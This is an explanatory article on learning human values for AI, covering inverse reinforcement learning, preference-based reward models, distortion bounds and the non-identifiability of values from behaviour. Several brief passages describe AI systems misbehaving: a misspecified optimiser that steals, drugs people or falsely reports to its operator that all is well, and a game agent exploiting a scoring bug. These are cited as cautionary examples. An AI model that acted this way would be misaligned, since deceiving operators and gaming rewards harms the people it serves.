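# Learning human values from choices or from access to how people evaluate

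## Values, choices and evaluative states

Value learning is the task of inferring what people value from evidence, so that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can act on those values. Some researchers record what people choose and infer the values that would explain those choices. Others try to access the evaluation behind the choice by asking people how they feel, measuring signals from the brain and body, predicting how someone would react to an outcome, or building a model of a person and examining its internal workings. Both approaches rely on assumptions about how the world leads a person to a choice, and they can produce different results for the same person.

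### Why values have to be learned

Writing values down directly, instead of having a system learn them, can leave out important constraints. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of curing cancer without harming the patient. A very capable system could meet this goal by stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, because nothing in the goal rules these out. More intelligence would not solve the problem, because a system could work out what its programmers meant and have no motive to do it. Soares compares this to people knowing that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and using contraceptives anyway.

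Adding rules to a system that maximises the wrong quantity blocks particular strategies but doesn't change what the system maximises. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and posture, and then building a system to produce as much of it as possible. Soares points out that cheap animatronic dolls would score best. If the programmers insist on real humans, the system can drug people, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Hibbard, who later acknowledged the flaw, was aiming at people's happiness and not at their choices, so targeting how people evaluate things does not by itself prevent this problem.

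Milder versions of the problem occur in ordinary engineering. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), even objectives that look well defined at first can produce unexpected behaviour when conditions change or the system optimises too hard.

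Nobody can write a rule for recognising a cat in a video, so engineers train recognisers on examples. Value learning takes the same approach to goals, but a person's choices provide examples of only some of their values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to make a choice that showed it. A system has to predict his attitude from other things it knows about him, and the more outcomes it can bring about, the more such predictions it needs.

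### Reward functions, planners and preference data

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as R and let it assign a value between −1 and 1 to every pair of a state and an action. What the person does in each state is the policy, π. Between them stands the planner, p, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included:

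p(R) = π

A weak chess player who badly wants to win may have the same reward function (R) as a grandmaster but a different planner (p), which turns that reward function into moves. An observer sees only the moves, or the policy (π). Armstrong and Mindermann note that, strictly speaking, a system needs only R, but it cannot infer R from behaviour without some knowledge of p.

Preference data record which of several options a person chose or ranked higher. Engineers use them to train reward models, networks that predict the number a reward function would give. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) names three techniques that assume a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system on people's judgements of its output, and direct preference optimization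 tunes a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. These techniques also need an account of how people form the preferences they express. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) warns that the system risks learning a poor approximation of the person's reward function if that account is poor.

There is an ambiguity in the word "reward" that matters later. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine. An observer who reads her choice as a sign of reward will conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding, when what she cares about is not having the flu. de Font-Reaulx separates the two by writing the total value of an outcome o as

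V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself and each Impact term is the difference it makes, by the person's own lights, to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ. Choices reflect V. On his account, inverse reinforcement learning ends up eliciting this total, and the reward function that helped to generate it stays hidden.

### Evaluative states and valence

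An evaluative state is a person's mental state of finding something good or bad. It can be a feeling, like disgust at spoiled milk, or a judgment, like the opinion that a dull committee does useful work. Valence is a narrower concept, referring to how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) describes it as a component of all affective states, which include bodily pains and pleasures, emotions, desires and moods. In pain, valence is separable from the sensory component, which represents where the damage is.

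Valence appeals to people who want to learn human values because it seems closely tied to how people decide. When people imagine several courses of action, they have feelings about each one, and they generally pick the one with the highest overall valence unless it conflicts with a goal they already have. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) builds on this idea. It defines values as the inputs to the process that generates decisions, and preferences as statistical regularities in the resulting actions. The agenda's best guess is that those inputs are valence, which would make value learning a problem for neuroscience. A commenter on the agenda agrees that the brain plausibly computes a single measure of this kind, but denies that this measure is what anyone means by "human values", a term that also covers tastes, intentions and ideals.

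The commenter has a point, and the psychology of valence gives further reasons for caution. Valence can be unconscious, so people cannot report all of it. Positive and negative valence rely on largely distinct brain networks, so a single scale from bad to good is a simplification, even though people can trade the two off. Valence also depends on belief. A wine tastes better to someone who expects it to, and jumping from an aeroplane is terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the jumper trusts the parachute.

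Philosophers also disagree about what valence is. On one theory, it is a command about the experience itself, "more of this" or "less of this". Carruthers argues instead that valence represents the adaptive value of things. If the first theory is right and valence drives every decision, then all of a person's decisions aim at getting certain experiences for themselves. On the second theory, valence can carry information about the world, but it is not obvious that people would endorse adaptive value on reflection.

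### From the world to a choice

It helps to set these pieces in order:

state of the world → beliefs about it → evaluation → decision process → choice

A person's evaluation produces reports and brain signals as well as choices. Someone who says "that was awful" reveals part of their evaluation, and so does someone whose pulse jumps.

Things can go wrong at any arrow. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on the operator and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second option. Here the error is between the world and the operator's belief about it. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. His choice is the same either way,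 so only information about his beliefs or his other tastes can separate the two explanations.

Where a method takes its evidence determines which links its designers have to model.

| Method | Where the evidence comes from | What the designers must model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from choices | The choice, at the end of the chain | The decision process, and the beliefs behind the evaluation |
| Self-report | A branch from the evaluation | How people turn an evaluation into words, and the beliefs behind it |
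| Brain and body signals | A branch from the evaluation | How the signal relates to the evaluation, and the beliefs behind it |
| Predicted reactions | A learned model's forecast of what a person would feel or say | The path from the world through belief to the reaction, including in unfamiliar situations |
| Simulated people | The conclusion a simulated person reaches after reflection | The whole person, and how reflection changes them |
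| The inside of a human model | A quantity within the model that stands for the evaluation | Which quantity that is, and how the model's concepts match the world |

The planner p in the previous formalism covers more than the fourth item in the chain. Armstrong and Mindermann count forgetfulness and false beliefs among the ways people depart from rationality, so p has to account for errors of belief as well as errors of decision.

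With better access to how people evaluate, a system no longer has to model how they make decisions, but it still has to account for their beliefs. If an operator believes a friend is safe, an instrument that measured the operator's evaluation perfectly would detect contentment even if the friend were in danger. People evaluate the world as they believe it to be, so a system meant to serve them has to know where their beliefs are wrong.

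### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists draw a parallel distinction between decision utility and experienced utility. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) define an outcome's decision utility as the weight it carries in a decision. Economists infer this weight from choices and then use it to explain choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while the person lives through it, which is roughly what Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in 1789.

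Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and snatches his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster indifferently. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. The same paper reviews experiments in which people with normal memories choose to repeat the more painful of two episodes, so the gap does not depend on brain damage.

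The paper divides experienced utility further. Instant utility is the pleasure or distress of a moment. Remembered utility is a person's later verdict on a whole episode, and predicted utility is a belief about how a future one will feel. Total utility is what the episode amounts to when someone adds up its moments by explicit rules. If u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that rescales it, leaving neutral moments at zero, total utility is

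U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

with no extra weight for moments that come sooner.

Kahneman and colleagues reject economists' two reasons for leaving experience out: that nobody can measure it, and that choices already contain the information because rational people optimise their own experience. Against the first, they point out that psychologists routinely measure loudness and felt temperature, which are just as private. They apply their theory only where "a separate value judgment", which no measurement of pleasure can supply, makes experience a relevant standard for the outcome in question.

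### Three senses of "value"

A person's values may be what they choose, what feels good to them, or what they endorse on reflection. The toaster example shows that the first two can differ. De Font-Reaulx's example of a smoker illustrates the third. The smoker wants to smoke because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and would not want to if he knew better. This raises the question of whether an AI system should get him cigarettes. Soares has this third sense in mind when he discusses systems that would do what their operators would want with more knowledge and more time to think.

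Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* divides the options more finely, listing dispositions to choose, evaluative attitudes such as desires and beliefs about what is good, representations of value below the level of awareness, and dispositions to treat some stimuli as rewarding. It proposes testing any of these as a target by asking whether a life that scored highly on that measure would be good for the person living it. Pleasure alone may fail this test, since direct brain stimulation might score very well and many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good. Reflection is a difficult target because it is often only hypothetical, and somebody has to decide what the person would know and how long they would think.

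### An episode or sleep

A man chooses each night between watching another episode of a series and going to sleep. Over 100 nights he picks the episode 80 times, but on most mornings he says he wishes he had slept. What should a system that serves him conclude about what he values?

If value is what he chooses, he values the episode more. A system that copied him would start it on about 80 nights in 100. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that copying can at best match what a person already does. To do better for him than he does for himself, the system must identify which of his choices are mistakes. He may misjudge at night how tired he will be, which is an error of belief. He may judge it correctly but give the next hour too much weight. Or he may be making no mistake, and he complains in the morning only because he is tired.

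If value is what feels good, we lack the facts to judge his choice, because nobody has measured how good his evenings or days feel. Kahneman and colleagues treat actions with immediate benefits and later drawbacks as an important case for their theory, because discounting the future favours such actions and weighing all moments equally removes that bias. The total could still favour the episode if he enjoys it enough and the tiredness is mild.

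Timing may influence his morning wish as well as his choice, so the wish may not be the best evidence of what he endorses. He makes the choice when the pleasure is at hand and the consequences are hours away, and the wish when the pleasure is over and the consequences are present. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant proposes learning first from what people want for their lives. Another replies that this assumes people can be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. The proposer answers that he is almost certainly mistaken about that too.

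A system that favors the man's morning judgments, or his nighttime ones, has adopted a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a person's value or error that observation alone cannot supply. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) gives as one example the rule that moral values outrank matters of taste. That rule doesn't help here, because a television series is a matter of taste. The man may have his own rule about which of his moods should take priority, and the system could ask him for it, but his answer might depend on the time of day.

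## Inferring values from choices

Suppose a system ignores the man's morning complaints and uses only his 100 nightly choices between watching an episode and sleeping. To infer a reward function from those choices, it still has to assume something about his planner. Most methods assume that people pick better options more often than worse ones, and that their mistakes are random.

### From behaviour to a reward function

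In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function and a program searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set the problem in a Markov decision process, a model of a task that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The observer knows all of this and watches what the person does, but doesn't know the reward function.

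If the person acts optimally, the action they take in each state must lead to a future at least as good as any alternative would. Write a₁ for the action they take in state s, P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s′) for the total discounted reward they can expect from s′ onwards. Then for every state s and every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

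where both sums run over the possible next states s′. The reward for being in s does not appear, because, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a set of lecture slides, it is the same whatever the person does next. V depends on the reward function, so each inequality rules out some candidates.

Too many reward functions satisfy the inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore add a heuristic that chooses, among the reward functions that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds this function efficiently. But people's real rewards may not make their behaviour beat the alternatives by so much. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a probability for each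 possible reward function from prior knowledge and the observed actions.

Real behaviour is also imperfect, so there may be no sensible reward function that makes all of it optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by giving every possible path a probability. They describe a path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and give each feature a weight. If f(path) is the list of feature counts and θ the list of weights, the path's reward is θ·f(path), and its probability is

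P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions would reproduce the average feature counts in people's recorded paths. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it favours no path beyond what matching those averages requires. Fitting the weights is a loop. The program calculates the average feature counts that its current weights predict, compares them with the recorded averages, raises the weight of any feature that people's paths contain more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the two match.

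They tested the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. For 7,403 trips not used in training, the model predicted the most likely route from the start and destination. The predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival form of inverse reinforcement learning.

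These predictions are good, but they do not show that the learned weights match the drivers' real ones. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a program matching a driver's feature counts performs as well as the driver, whatever the driver's real weights are. Matching feature counts is enough for recommending routes in Pittsburgh, but a system that will act in situations its human examples never covered needs the correct weights.

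The weights also refer to roads and turns, not to anything people would call a value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn a separate reward for each of several named values, along with weights for how much each agent cares about each one. So far they have tested this in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice. Correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn in the route-choice simulation.

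### Noisy rationality

The exponential formula works for choices of any kind. If a person chooses from a set of options C, and r(c) is the reward of option c, then

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. This is the noisy-rationality assumption, and β is its rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows they pick the best option more and more reliably, and in the limit they never miss it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Assuming as little as possible beyond that produces the formula, and a wider margin means a lower β.

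For the man with the television series, the formula gives

0.8 / 0.2 = exp(β [r(episode) − r(sleep)])

so β times the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, the episode is worth 1.39 more to him than sleep. If β is 2 the gap is 0.69, and if β is 0.5 it is 2.77. The choices reveal only the product, so researchers usually fix β at 1 and treat the gap as having no units. A hundred nights is also a small sample, and a 95% interval for the product runs from about 0.9 to 1.9.

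This reading treats the 20 nights he went to sleep as mistakes. A system that maximised the inferred reward would therefore start the episode every night, rather than on 80 nights in 100 as he did. The formula also allows only for random error, so if he consistently overrates the next hour, the gap of 1.39 will count that bias as value.

### Comparisons and reward models

With two options and β absorbed into the reward, noisy rationality becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

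P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Developers of language models rely on this equation because they lack a reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and the transition adds it to the end of the text. The only unknown part is the reward, which measures how good the finished text is.

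To fill that gap, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which they choose. They then train a reward model to minimise

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. If the network scores the chosen response 2 points higher, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the chosen response 2 points lower, the comparison adds 2.13. Training on the man's 100 nights would settle on a gap of exactly ln 4.

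Next, developers adjust the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write the objective, for a single prompt, as

maximise E[r(y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and E[r(y)] is the average reward of π's responses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r(y)/λ) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a model starts out recommending the episode and sleep equally often, then with the reward gap of 1.39 and λ = 1, it ends up recommending the episode 80% of the time. With λ = 0.5 it does so 94% of the time, and with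 λ = 0.1 the odds are about a million to one in favor of the episode.

Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It does this by replacing r in the loss with λ log(π/π_ref), the reward that this solution implies.

Researchers disagree about how closely learning from people's judgements is related to inverse reinforcement learning. Sun and van der Schaar treat the two as part of the same family. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers train language models, calls learning a reward from behaviour "oddly absent" from the practice. Both methods infer a reward from choices, but inverse reinforcement learning uses the choices people make while performing a task, rather than their judgements of someone else's attempt. Lambert's practical reason for preferring judgements is that people can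 say which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one.

### Treating all feedback as a choice

People reveal what they want in many ways besides comparing options. Jeon and colleagues propose treating all of them as noisily rational choices, even when nobody gave the person a list of options. Their method requires the set of options the person could have chosen from and a "grounding function" that translates each option into robot behaviour, since only behaviour has a reward.

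| What the person does | Options the person is assumed to have | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two robot movements | The two movements | Itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every movement they could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Pushes the robot aside | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |
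| Gives an instruction | Everything they could have said | The movements that fit the words, all equally likely |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function they could have written | What the robot would do under each one |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past actions that would have led to that state |

The last row covers evidence that nobody meant to give. If the shoes in a hallway are neatly lined up, somebody probably took the trouble to arrange them, so a cleaning robot can infer that it should leave them that way. Because each kind of evidence comes with a probability, a system can use Bayes' rule to combine the evidence into one estimate of the reward.

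The method depends on correctly identifying the options a person had, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk when the system can't observe them. If a diner orders soup from a menu of ten dishes, a system that assumes all ten were available will conclude that the diner prefers soup to the other nine. But if the kitchen had run out of everything else, the order is almost no evidence of the diner's tastes. The order is the same in both cases, so the system has to learn which dishes were available some other way.

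### Assistance games

Many of these methods produce a single reward function, which the system then maximises as though it were correct. In an assistance game, the system stays uncertain about the reward function. The person and the system both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The system assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions, updates them as the person acts, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under those probabilities. In a well-known version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, both players benefit when the system learns about the reward, so the person has a reason to teach it and it has a reason to ask questions.

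Suppose a system thinks there is a 70% chance that the man values the episode 1 more than sleep, and a 30% chance that he values it 2 less. Starting the episode has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, compared with 0 for sleep, so a system that acted only on its best guess would start it. Now suppose the system can ask him, that interrupting him lowers the value by 0.1, and that he always answers correctly. The system would then start the episode only if he values it more than sleep, so asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6, compared with 0.1 for starting the episode without asking.

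The same calculation can give a machine a reason to accept being switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the planned action is bad. The benefit of deferring to the person depends on how good that evidence is. If the man's answers were no better than coin flips, asking him and following the answer would be worth −0.05, and the system would do better to ignore him. The benefit also shrinks when a system becomes confident, rightly or wrongly, because it then has little left to learn from him. An assistance game still needs a model of how people choose and a list of possible reward functions that includes the right one.

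### What comparisons lose about strength

Imagine that 100 people compare two responses, A and B. Sixty slightly prefer A and forty strongly prefer B. On a scale from 0 to 1, their utilities are:

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If everyone reliably picks the response they prefer, A wins 60 comparisons to 40. A reward model fitted to these data scores A higher than B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and training pushes the language model towards A. But B is much better on average. The data don't capture this, because they would be the same if the 40 people who prefer B had barely cared.

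The problem shrinks when people make mistakes. Suppose each person follows the noisy-rationality formula with β = 5. The sixty choose A 62% of the time, because the difference is small for them, while the forty choose B 98% of the time. A's share of the comparisons falls to 38%, so B wins, as it does in this example whenever β is below about 16. People with weak preferences make more mistakes, and their choices mostly cancel out, so the pattern of mistakes carries some information about how strong preferences are.

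It does not carry enough. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by what they call distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method actually achieves, in the worst case. In the example with reliable choices it is 0.66/0.40, or 1.65. They prove that when each person contributes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

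(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited people. This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The reason is the shape of σ, which flattens out. At β = 5, a preference of strength 0.1 raises the chance of picking the better option 12 percentage points above half, and a preference ten times as strong raises it by only 49. Their proof uses this to construct a population in which a small minority loves one response, everyone else slightly prefers all the others, and every pair of responses ties at 50%. Nothing in the comparisons then identifies the response with the highest average.

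Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse than this limit. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum, and it can grow exponentially with β when the language model must stay close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization has the same problem in the same analysis. The error can also favour a minority. In one construction, the reward model learns mostly from comparisons with a popular response that the language model can hardly ever produce. Of the two responses the language model can produce, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that only a tiny minority likes.

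An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does reach the limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in comparisons, without fitting a reward function. In the example above, with two options and reliable choices, it would still pick A.

These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees and measured the result with ratings they had held back. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. Their method, which uses information about users to give different groups different responses, reduced this to 1.08. It helps most when the members of a group share a favourite. When the information about users is unrelated to their tastes, the earlier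 limit still applies.

All of these figures depend on the normative assumptions that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's and that the average is the right thing to maximise.

### Asking how much better

Strength also matters within a single person's preferences. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider developers choosing between two models. One model gives a better answer to the first of two prompts, and the other gives a better answer to the second. Two developers might agree about which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any algorithm that used only comparisons would choose the same model for both developers, and one of them would get the wrong model.

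The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of preferences from how often people choose each response, which partly worked in the example of the 100 people. But frequency depends on how easy it is to see which response is better as well as on how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people will almost always choose a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, but the stakes are very different. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which isn't enough to measure a frequency.

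Their solution is to ask for a price. Five labellers said how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than simple comparisons. If w is the price for moving from y to y′, the reward model minimises

Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

so that an improvement worth five times as much counts five times as much. Whitfill and Slocum also adapted direct preference optimization to use prices. In one experiment, the two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which whole model they preferred. The version with prices chose that model in 90% of 401 cases, and the standard version in 83%.

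Full training on a small language model gave more modest results. The two versions favoured the better response about equally often, 51.6% with prices and 51.1% for the standard version without them. Weighting each case by its price raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On questions of style, the standard version did better, 66.7% to 55.6%. This pattern fits the theory that prices should shift effort from small improvements to large ones without increasing the number of correct choices.

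Prices have weaknesses too. The labellers named sums without paying them, and people may not pay what they say they would. The researchers also propose dividing each labeller's prices by that labeller's standard deviation, to put all the prices on one scale. This stops labellers who name large sums from dominating the data, but it also removes differences in how much people care overall, because someone with mild opinions about everything ends up with the same spread as someone with strong ones. Developers can therefore use the method to find which prompts matter most, but not to settle the dispute between the sixty and the forty.

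### Preference data in 2026

Developers now have alternatives to preference data for some tasks. In a lecture describing practice as of 2026, Lambert explains that much of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable one, relies on some notion of a correct answer, such as a solved equation or a program that passes its tests. Developers use preferences for questions without a correct answer, such as which poem is better or which explanation is clearer. Some preference data no longer involve a human choice. For example, to teach a model to follow instructions, developers can generate one response with a constraint, such as writing entirely in lower case, and another without it. They then use a program to check that the first response obeys the constraint, and label it the winner.

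When people make the comparisons themselves, they often report how strongly they prefer one response. Labellers for early versions of the language model Claude used an eight-point scale, from A being far better to B being far better. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, because the Bradley-Terry loss uses that form. Developers may keep separate ratings of individual responses, but they don't usually train on them.

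Outsiders cannot easily check how well any of this works. A typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and developers throw away much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for. Developers normally keep their instructions to labellers private, and very few open models come with both their human preference data and an account of how it was collected.

Comparisons are also used to evaluate language models. Arena, a company that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous responses, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to other companies. In 2025 its leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, ranked models with the same Bradley-Terry fit used to train reward models, so the results of Gölz and colleagues apply to it too. Its top-ranked model could serve the average user much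 worse than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues also found that this gap can grow without limit when some pairs of models are compared far more often than others, and the leaderboard deliberately showed users new and highly ranked models more often.

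## Why choices leave values undetermined

The man's 80 episodes in 100 nights gave a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the episode, on the assumption that his mistakes are random. Suppose instead that they follow a pattern. He values sleep more than the episode, by 1.61, but at the moment of decision anything he can enjoy immediately gets an extra pull of 3.00. In the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, only the sum matters:

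−1.61 + 3.00 = 1.39

So he again picks the episode 80 times in 100.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the episode minus value of sleep | +1.39 | −1.61 |
| Pull toward the immediate option | 0 | 3.00 |
| Episodes predicted in 100 nights | 80 | 80 |
| What a system should do for him | Start the episode | Help him get to sleep |

Watching him for longer can't show which explanation is right, because any sequence of choices is equally likely under both. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them stay the same whether the system has seen 100 nights or 10,000. Starting the episode is the better choice if the first explanation has more than a 54% (1.61/3.00) chance of being right, and that chance comes entirely from the designers' prior assumptions. His morning complaints may favour the second explanation, but only if the designers assume something about what the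 complaints mean.

### Which ambiguities matter

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, because adding 10 to every reward or doubling them all leaves the best choices the same. The scale and the added constant matter only when someone compares rewards between people.

Potential shaping, a less obvious case, assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Entering a state s′ adds γΦ(s′), and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′). These terms cancel after discounting, so the total reward for a path changes only by an amount that depends on its starting state. For a given environment and discount factor, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies identically only if they differ by shaping, by scale, or by moving reward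 between the possible results of an action without changing its average.

Other ambiguities disappear with more varied evidence. A woman who always drives to work by the motorway may like motorways, or she may like arriving early. If roadworks made the motorway slower than the back roads, her next few trips would show which. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an observer can remove such ambiguity by watching a person who chooses optimally in enough different environments. Without that variety, the inferred reward may fail in new situations. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard planners, even when correct, guarantees that the inferred reward will still work when the effects of actions change.

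We could infer less from the roadworks if the woman might be misjudging the traffic or driving on the motorway out of habit. Each new trip would then have its own set of possible explanations. This third kind of ambiguity comes from not knowing how irrational a person is, and varied evidence may not remove it.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

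A planner is any function from reward functions to policies, so let p be the planner that always returns the person's policy π. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so the person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

That planner describes someone who would act the same way whatever they wanted, and nobody is like that. It is one of three extreme explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann construct. They treat policies as deterministic, so the table applies all three explanations to a man who always puts on the episode.

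| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, and would put on the episode whatever he wanted |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does in each state, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does in each state, 0 for anything else | He wants to do anything else, and always picks the worst option |

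All three reproduce his behaviour perfectly. A system that used the first would have no reason to do anything for him. One that used the second would keep his life exactly as it is, and one that used the third would try to stop him doing whatever he now does.

The third pair is a case of something more general. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R explain a person's behaviour, then −p and −R explain it too, because

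−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Every sensible account of a person therefore has a mirror image in which they want the opposite of everything and pursue it backwards.

Opposite motives can also explain a single choice by a sensible person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, takes his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens, and calls in order to lose. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand. Someone who could read Alice's decision process might be able to tell which is right, but would first have to know what its parts represented. The same difficulty arises in reading the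 inside of a learned model of a person.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

If behaviour rules out no reward function, a system might look for a cautious policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that such caution can achieve little. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would have earned. For any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

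Reversing the rewards shows why. Write V(π) for what policy π earns under R. Under −R it earns −V(π), and the best policy for −R is the worst one for R. The two regrets therefore add up to

[max V − V(π)] + [V(π) − min V] = max V − min V

The policy's own score cancels out, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half of max V − min V. The largest possible regret comes from the R that makes this difference largest.

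In a single choice between starting the episode and sleeping, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A system that always starts the episode could incur that full regret. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected regret to 1, the lowest limit any strategy can guarantee. These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, most of which few people would take seriously. But any reason for dismissing those functions must come from something other than the man's behaviour.

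### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would help identify people's values from their choices. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

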